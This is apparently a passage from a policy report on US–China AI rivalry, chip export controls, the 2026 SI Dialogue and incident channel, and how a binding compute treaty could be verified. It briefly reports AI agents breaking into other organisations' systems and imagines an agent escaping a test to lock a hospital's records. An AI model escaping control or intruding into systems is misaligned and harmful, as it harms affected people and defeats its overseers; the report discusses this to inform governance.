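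Qian thinks the belief that America must "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. It is fair to ask someone who opposes a 30-day review because the lead is too small how large the lead would need to be. If they would oppose the review no matter how large the lead was, its size isn't their real objection.

### Whether China races without rules

Chinese companies have been under binding national AI rules for longer than American companies, although people who make the race argument usually assume that China imposes no comparable restrictions. Since 2022, Chinese companies have had to register certain recommendation algorithms with the government. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.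 Regulators can therefore keep a model off the Chinese market, a power that Congress has not given to any American agency.

These rules are not mainly about catastrophic risk. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to check for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them. The Chinese rules show that a country can require approval before release and still have competitive AI companies, but they give little evidence of whether China would slow down at the frontier.

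Beijing might go further. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. If "whole life cycle" includes training, the new standards would cover the stage that the 2023 measures leave out.

Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

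There are good reasons to be sceptical. China has only planned to speed up legislation, and its cabinet had already put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without producing one. Warnings are also easy to issue, and they help China present itself as the responsible power in global negotiations. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal to slow down an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. One of Alexander's readers warned that Beijing might support sincere Chinese safety researchers for its own purposes, and suggested watching for requests that America make concessions first in return for a promise that China will follow.

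Alexander doubts that Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence, because they reportedly make their companies use inferior Chinese chips to build up a domestic industry. Krishnan replies that the head of DeepSeek does believe in it, and that the Party can change direction very fast.

The *Qiushi* essay is still harder to dismiss than a speech at an international summit, because its main readers are Party officials. It suggests that some people in Beijing now put the risk, in the game's terms, nearer to 6% than 1%. But Chinese leaders could believe the essay and still race if they expected the United States to.

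### Whether Washington follows its own argument

Mint reported that in September 2026 Trump asked American companies not to slow down, so that the United States could keep its dominance over China. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". If he meant it, he should have been at least as careful about selling China the chips it needs to catch up as he was about American companies slowing down.

Chip controls matter much more to the race than safety rules do. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China a more advanced Nvidia chip than the H200 could reduce America's advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion as before, that would shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months, compared with less than a week for the safety rules. Alexander complained that some of the people most afraid that safety regulation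 would lose the race, including Sacks, also wanted to loosen chip controls.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

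Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology and give it less reason to develop its own. Alexander thinks this is naive, because China wants to be self-sufficient whatever America sells it. The evidence since then mostly supports him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The licences may therefore have reduced America's lead only slightly, largely because Chinese companies bought few of the chips. Approving them would still have been an odd risk for an administration that believed every month was vital.

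In November the administration's policy became more consistent with its argument about competition with China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, to stop Chinese developers from getting around the export controls by renting advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Some data centers that already provide these services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

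The rule could affect the lead far more than a 30-day review. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' sources. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, though one source also blamed American safeguards against copying. Developers that also train on Chinese hardware depend less on overseas data centers than Moonshot and Alibaba do, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can handle long training runs. Moonshot is meanwhile looking to rent computing power in Europe.

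Competition with China has not prevented either country from regulating AI. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require some public-facing services to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. In the US, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws argued that state rules would hold back American companies in the race with China, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The vote preserved states' ability to regulate AI but did not create federal rules.

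Members of both parties now want to put chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. A ban in law would be harder for a president to relax than a Commerce Department rule. At the start of December, lawmakers were still circulating versions of the text for the final bill. Hakeem Jeffries and Mike Johnson both support adding chip restrictions, although Johnson has warned against government control of AI. If the restrictions become law, Congress will have imposed a binding rule on the world's leading AI chipmaker, mainly because of rivalry with China.

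## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

Three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued its rule to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced American chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026), but the presidents still met and discussed the dangers of AI. Since 2023, the two governments have competed over AI while also holding talks about it.

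The United States and China have not signed a treaty on AI or created any other binding rule. Their talks have mostly produced a few sentences in readouts, the summaries that each government writes separately after a meeting. A promise that appears in both readouts is fairly safe to call an agreement. When only one side reports a promise, the report may well be accurate, but the other side has not committed itself publicly and can later give a different account of the conversation.

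### Talks under Biden

At the start of November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On 15 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments, and China also listed such talks among the results. Neither side published a date or an agenda for the talks. The *South China Morning Post* had reported beforehand that the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise.

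US and Chinese officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The US side said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made one specific promise at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. The United States had already adopted a similar policy for its own forces in 2022, so the promise changed little for Washington. It was a bigger step for China. American officials had publicly asked China for such a commitment that spring.

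The promise is narrow and hard to check. Neither government defined human control or offered the other a way to learn how its nuclear command system works. A leader with a few minutes to respond to an AI's warning of an attack would still formally control the decision, even without time to question the warning.

The timing makes the Lima statement more impressive, though. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later the two presidents still agreed on a single sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped to prepare it, but the Americans had been asking for the promise before then, so it is hard to credit the talks with the result.

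### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed on a truce in their trade war but made no agreement on AI. They next met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president in almost nine years.

Specialists had expected AI safety to be one of the summit's main subjects. Afterwards, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, called the promise of the newly announced consultation channels "uncertain". A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

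The American summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a general commitment to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The following September, the two governments said that they were establishing an AI dialogue, so in May they had probably agreed on no more than the idea of one. They moved faster on trade. In Beijing in May, the presidents chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and both were running by September.

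### Washington, September 2026

By the time Xi visited Washington, from 23 to 25 September, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government data portal. AI executives briefed the UN Security Council on the technology's risks that week, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

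Much of the preparation took place the weekend before, when American and Chinese officials met for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams had also discussed AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

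Trump then lowered expectations by writing on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi sounded more concerned at the White House on 24 September, when he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

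Late the next night the administration published a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the passage on AI, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, it announced two things:

- a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November 2026
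- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"

China published almost the same text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together. They differ mainly in that China's version has "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November". The dialogue and the channel are both real agreements by the test of matching readouts.

The difference over "SI" is minor, but it shows why the test is useful, because an American official can sincerely describe as agreed something that China has only declined to dispute. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, and Trump said Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI".

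The announcement is compatible with Trump's wish to leave AI where it was, because talking about risks and setting up a line for emergencies do not slow anyone down. Neither government promised to test a model, limit a training run or require anything of its companies. The US trade representative said there was nothing specific and new. That is a fair description of the summit if he meant rules, but a less fair one of the incident channel, which the Biden talks had not produced.

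The channel is meant for cases where one country cannot tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American company's agent escaped during a test and got into the computers of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might respond to it as a deliberate attack. The Australian breach makes such a case plausible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how either government would now reassure the other.

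But neither text defined an incident or named anyone to take the call. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work could matter if an AI incident looked like the start of a war.

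The two sides also had different ideas about where the talks should lead. On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent was more practical, saying later discussions could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and how to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from using AI to acquire cyber and biological weapons. Both governments have an obvious interest in the second subject because such groups threaten them both.

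### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before the next meeting, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about how much the two countries' interests differed.

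An exchange like this would be modest but useful. Each country already assesses some models before release, and a test that catches a dangerous ability in one country's models could catch it in the other's. It would also carry some risk, because a detailed account of how to test for hacking skill can help someone train a model to hack. Neither Bessent's interview after the summit, as The Straits Times reported it, nor the Chinese readout mentioned an exchange of testing methods.

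Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They also had trade, Taiwan, Iran and farm exports to discuss. In the Chinese readout, carried by Global Times, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had said much the same in Washington. The readout did not present his statement at APEC as a new joint commitment.

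### The military promise

A day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

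Bessent also gave two versions of the promise, with very different consequences. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an offensive and AI-controlled drones then chose their own targets for a week, that would break the first version but not the second, because a human launched the operation. The first version might also rule out AI in ships' missile defences, which have to fire faster than a person can react. It is hard to believe that either military agreed to that in an hour-long meeting about many other things.

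Even under the second version, a person could be involved without really deciding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He agreed with the principle of human involvement, but warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

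The Lima promise of 2024 covers far less, but there is much better evidence that China made it. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with what Bessent said, but it does not confirm a promise about military operations.

The two governments put a security promise in writing that week. On the day Trump and Xi met, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). The two governments could also have published a sentence about military AI. Perhaps the presidents agreed on the principle and their officials had no time to negotiate the wording, or perhaps China did not want to publish it. We can't tell which from Bessent's account alone.

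### "Globalist regulation" and "joint guardrails"

Two statements Trump made about AI rules that week are hard to reconcile. At the APEC summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that it might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

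This was a change from September, when Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. One plausible explanation is that he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies, and would accept an arrangement that he and Xi control. He described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, so he may see little reason to involve anyone else. If so, the talks suit both governments, because Beijing can present them as a step towards governance through the UN while Trump can treat them as an alternative to it.

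The guardrails do not yet count as an agreement. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also described the guardrails as something the two sides were "going to do". "Guardrails" could mean limits on dangerous models or a longer list of subjects for officials to discuss. Reporting that the two countries have settled on a minimum set of guardrails would require a text from at least one government, and preferably from both.

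### Whether the Dialogue has met and the channel works

Whether the SI Dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. The September texts mention the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted the talks before the Washington summit as the first. Yeni Şafak called the November talks the inaugural round. The Korea Times thought the November exchange probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi itself.

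If a conversation between the presidents counts as a session, the Dialogue met on schedule in Shenzhen. But there is no public record of officials and technical experts meeting with an agenda since the two governments announced the Dialogue. That absence is more notable because China publicised the first meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade. Its Commerce Ministry announced that the board had met by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

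There is also no sign that the incident channel is operating. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the news agency AFP wrote that the leaders would try to bring the idea "closer to fruition", so evidently it was not operating then. Neither the Chinese readout nor Trump's press conference, as KJZZ reported it, announced that the channel had opened. Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers privately, but as of early December 2026 the channel is best described as something the two governments have promised to build.

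Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. This would be their fourth meeting of the year and another chance to announce who will staff the channel and when it will open.

### How strong the agreements are

The US–China agreements place no duties on companies, so none strictly belongs on the five-step scale from voluntary testing to a pause. The table shows the nearest equivalent step where there is one.

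| Promise | Who published it | Nearest step on the scale | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (2023) | Both governments | None | One round, in May 2024 |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | None; it concerns armed forces | No public means of checking |
| SI Dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments | None | Presidents discussed AI in November; no announced session of officials |
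| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Incident reporting (2), but with no duty to report | No sign that it is operating |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Bessent, before the summit | Voluntary testing (1) | No announced exchange |
| Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | None; it concerns armed forces | No text or explanation |
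| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump, at a press conference | Unclear | No text |

The United States and China have not agreed to anything like an independent audit, a power to block a model or a limit on development. Even their incident channel is weaker than California's reporting law, under which the state can penalise a company that fails to report a critical safety incident. The September agreement would give the United States no remedy if China did not report an escaped agent.

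The two governments have therefore agreed to much less than each has done alone. China can keep a chatbot off its market until the company passes a security assessment, and the United States took two Anthropic models offline with a single letter. Both governments are willing to control AI companies, but they have been unwilling to accept limits that their rival could hold them to, which is a separate and probably harder obstacle.

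The nuclear promise is the partial exception, because it rules something out. But both countries would have good reasons to keep it even without an agreement, since no leader wants to lose control of nuclear weapons. It shows that they can agree on a shared danger when neither gives up an advantage. It provides little evidence about whether they could agree to build less powerful AI.

### How much more the relationship can bear

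Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the Washington summit may already have achieved close to the most that the current relationship allows. On a panel reported by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Each country therefore has a reason to avoid limits, the United States to protect its lead and China to close the gap. McGuire still sees some value in dialogue, which could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

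Other analysts are similarly doubtful about a large agreement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more comfortable with talks. If Chan is right, a smaller lead could make Washington less willing to talk just as the risks increased.

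The more optimistic view is that small agreements lead to larger ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. The analysts cited by CBS News likewise thought the September summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

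The Biden talks are the best available test of this view, and they give it limited support. The Woodside summit did lead to the Geneva talks, and the Lima statement followed six months later. But the process then stopped, and in 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue instead of reconvening the old one. Governments can make a new promise at each summit without carrying out the previous one, which is roughly what has happened with the incident channel so far.

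On the other hand, Biden and Trump disagreed about almost everything in AI policy, yet both discussed AI's risks with Xi. This suggests that the reasons for talking do not depend on one president's views. The talks also survived the new chip rule in November, whereas China suspended the nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

The arrangement may still depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is reassuring for now, but the dialogue has to outlast Trump's term. The expiry of the trade truce on 10 January 2027 is a more immediate danger. Bessent is involved in both the trade and AI talks, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily delay the AI discussions, whatever either side thought about the risks of AI.

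So far, the record fits McGuire's judgment better than the optimists'. He made it after the Washington meeting, and the Shenzhen meeting added no AI commitment that both governments have published. But officials have had only two months to turn a summit announcement into a working system, and McGuire was describing the current relationship, which can change. If the governments name people to run the incident channel and agree on what they must report, that will be good evidence that the talks are making progress. If they only announce the same channel again at another summit, that would support McGuire's judgment.

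## What a binding US–China agreement would need

The US–China talks face both political and technical obstacles to a binding limit on AI. Neither government wants foreign inspectors in its data centers, and nobody yet knows how to prove, for instance, that a company has deleted every copy of a model. How much each obstacle matters depends on the agreement. A channel for communicating about AI incidents needs almost no new technology, but a lasting limit on AI development needs quite a lot.

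### A working incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the channel to let either country promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that before this can happen, each government must require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, since officials can't warn the other country about incidents they don't know about. He said the two governments must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other.

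Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test on a Monday, gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, and locks its patient records. The hospital sees an intrusion from American servers, but the company doesn't notice until Thursday.

No federal law requires the company to tell anyone. California's SB 53 normally gives it 15 days to report to a state emergency office. The law also requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the company may not know whether any patients in Chengdu were hurt. Even if it does report, Beijing might not hear from Washington until 18 days after the break-in.

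Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline, Beijing could have an explanation within about three days of an incident. Congress's vote on incident reporting will therefore also determine how much information Washington can share through the new channel. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill would expand the reporting duty, according to Lau and colleagues.

If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital, Chinese law might require a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. But Washington would depend heavily on Beijing to pass the report on. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60%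 of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks from their products.

The threshold for reporting an incident is also hard to set. If governments wait for confirmed deaths, the warning comes too late to prevent a misunderstanding, but if they report every unauthorised login, nobody will read the reports. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a short list of events for governments to escalate before harm is confirmed, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control. The Chengdu case would qualify as soon as the company noticed it. But the company's government would then have to admit fault before knowing how bad the damage was, which few governments like to do.

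Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose starting with a voluntary channel rather than waiting for good domestic incident reporting, which could take too long. This seems right, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in without a federal law requiring it to. The channel can therefore open without a domestic law, but without one Washington can pass on only what companies choose to reveal.

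A channel also fails if nobody answers. Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The separate line between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh would therefore give the AI channel to civilians. They suggest the State Department, with technical help from CAISI, for the US, and the foreign ministry, with the internet regulator, for China. Staff would use the channel regularly for routine exchanges, so that an emergency call would not be their first contact. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren write that the two countries' long-running talks on military safety at sea suggest a dialogue lasts longer when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

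### Counting the chips

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants the talks to aim for constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue about risk like an arms-control negotiation. The talks so far can fairly be called a dialogue about risk, but it is hard to see how the two countries could reach a binding limit without negotiating as they would over arms control.

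The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set a strict limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing power to train as the ban would allow.

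To check any such limit, inspectors first need to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty with Beijing, but the draft treaty notes that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

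Existing chips are much harder to track. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Some have been smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives an estimate of 100,000 export-controlled chips smuggled into China in one year, with a plausible range of tens of thousands to a million.

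Chips could also help to verify their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Nvidia has developed its own tracking software, and Lau and colleagues report that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee has passed the act, which would require location checks.

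In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, which would defeat a location check that relies on it. They propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, but have tested this only on a small scale. China also has reasons to distrust American tracking. In *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Shilov reports that China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that tracking functions could give the US government a back door. A treaty would need a system that engineers from both countries could take apart and examine.

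### Finding hidden data centers

Each country would then declare its data centers and let inspectors visit them. The obvious way to cheat is to leave one off the list. Satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because it needs far more cooling equipment than an ordinary building of its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that examined satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 chips or more. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty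 Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, it would reach two possible limits in roughly these times:

| Size of hidden site (H100s) | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
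| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless someone is hiding it | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 10 months | 80 years |

A country could probably verify a limit of 10²⁶ operations today with satellites, spies and inspectors, though a determined cheater might still escape detection. These methods would not work for a limit of 10²⁴, because a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed it every month. This is why the draft treaty covers clusters as small as 16 chips, which would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Politics is therefore the main obstacle to the higher limit, while the lower one also faces a serious technical problem.

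Secret military sites are a problem at any level. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects governments to resist inspections of military data centers. Even a government that complied with the agreement would have to prove it to its rival.

### Monitoring training runs

Inspectors also have to check what the declared chips are doing, ideally without learning company secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The company declares the model, data and code it used. Devices on the cables between the chips record the traffic, and a small computer that both countries trust reruns part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Power meters help show whether the chips did any undeclared work. Security features inside the chips could provide a further check.

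Most of this technology has only been proposed. Baker and colleagues think someone determined to cheat could probably get around the chip features, cable devices and meters until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that was suppressing leaks.

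Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips stay off. This is technically simple, but it would stop companies from running their existing models and so cost them most of their AI revenue. Better monitoring would make a deal politically easier because companies could keep selling those models.

Cheats could also spread a training run over many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor. This is less efficient because the chips exchange data over slower connections, but frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for doing it. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, although a skilled adversary might disguise it.

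Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training no longer helps much. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training creates many copies. Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem. A treaty signed after a catastrophe might therefore have to control the use of AI, which would be far more intrusive than controlling how companies build it.

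### Why limits on computing power weaken

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Estimates cited by Barnett put the improvement at three to 60 times a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or in about 14 months at the fastest. A limit that satellites can help enforce would then no longer stop the models it was meant to stop, and the two countries would have to replace it with one much harder to check.

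The erosion might be slower under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of these gains depend on ever-larger training runs, so a cap on size could also slow the discovery of better methods. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, although progress at the frontier comes mainly from more computing power, the amount needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 during the period it covers. That fall matters more for a treaty than what drives the frontier, because a treaty has to account for how much computing power someone needs to reach a fixed level of danger.

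For this reason the draft treaty would restrict some AI research as well as computing power, though this would be difficult to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the new methods behind them. No known method could find every cluster that small. Scher lists 28 ways to check on research instead, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors, sting operations and software that screens a company's code. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors might be able to keep track of them. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are much easier to copy and hide than people.

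Restricting research would also be politically harder than limiting hardware. Scientists would object, and American courts might strike down some of the restrictions. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges treated source code as protected speech.

Barnett thinks governments could reverse the political influence of AI companies and their own refusal to accept inspections. Elections can also replace a hostile Senate. But he thinks it is almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress. Once a training method is published, nobody can withdraw it. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, so he has a reason to stress urgency. But his immediate proposals don't require anyone to agree to a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and pay for research on monitoring.

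### Precedents from arms control

Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as evidence that a severe threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. During the crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They settled the treaty's text in less than two weeks, but they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the crisis sped up work that was already under way.

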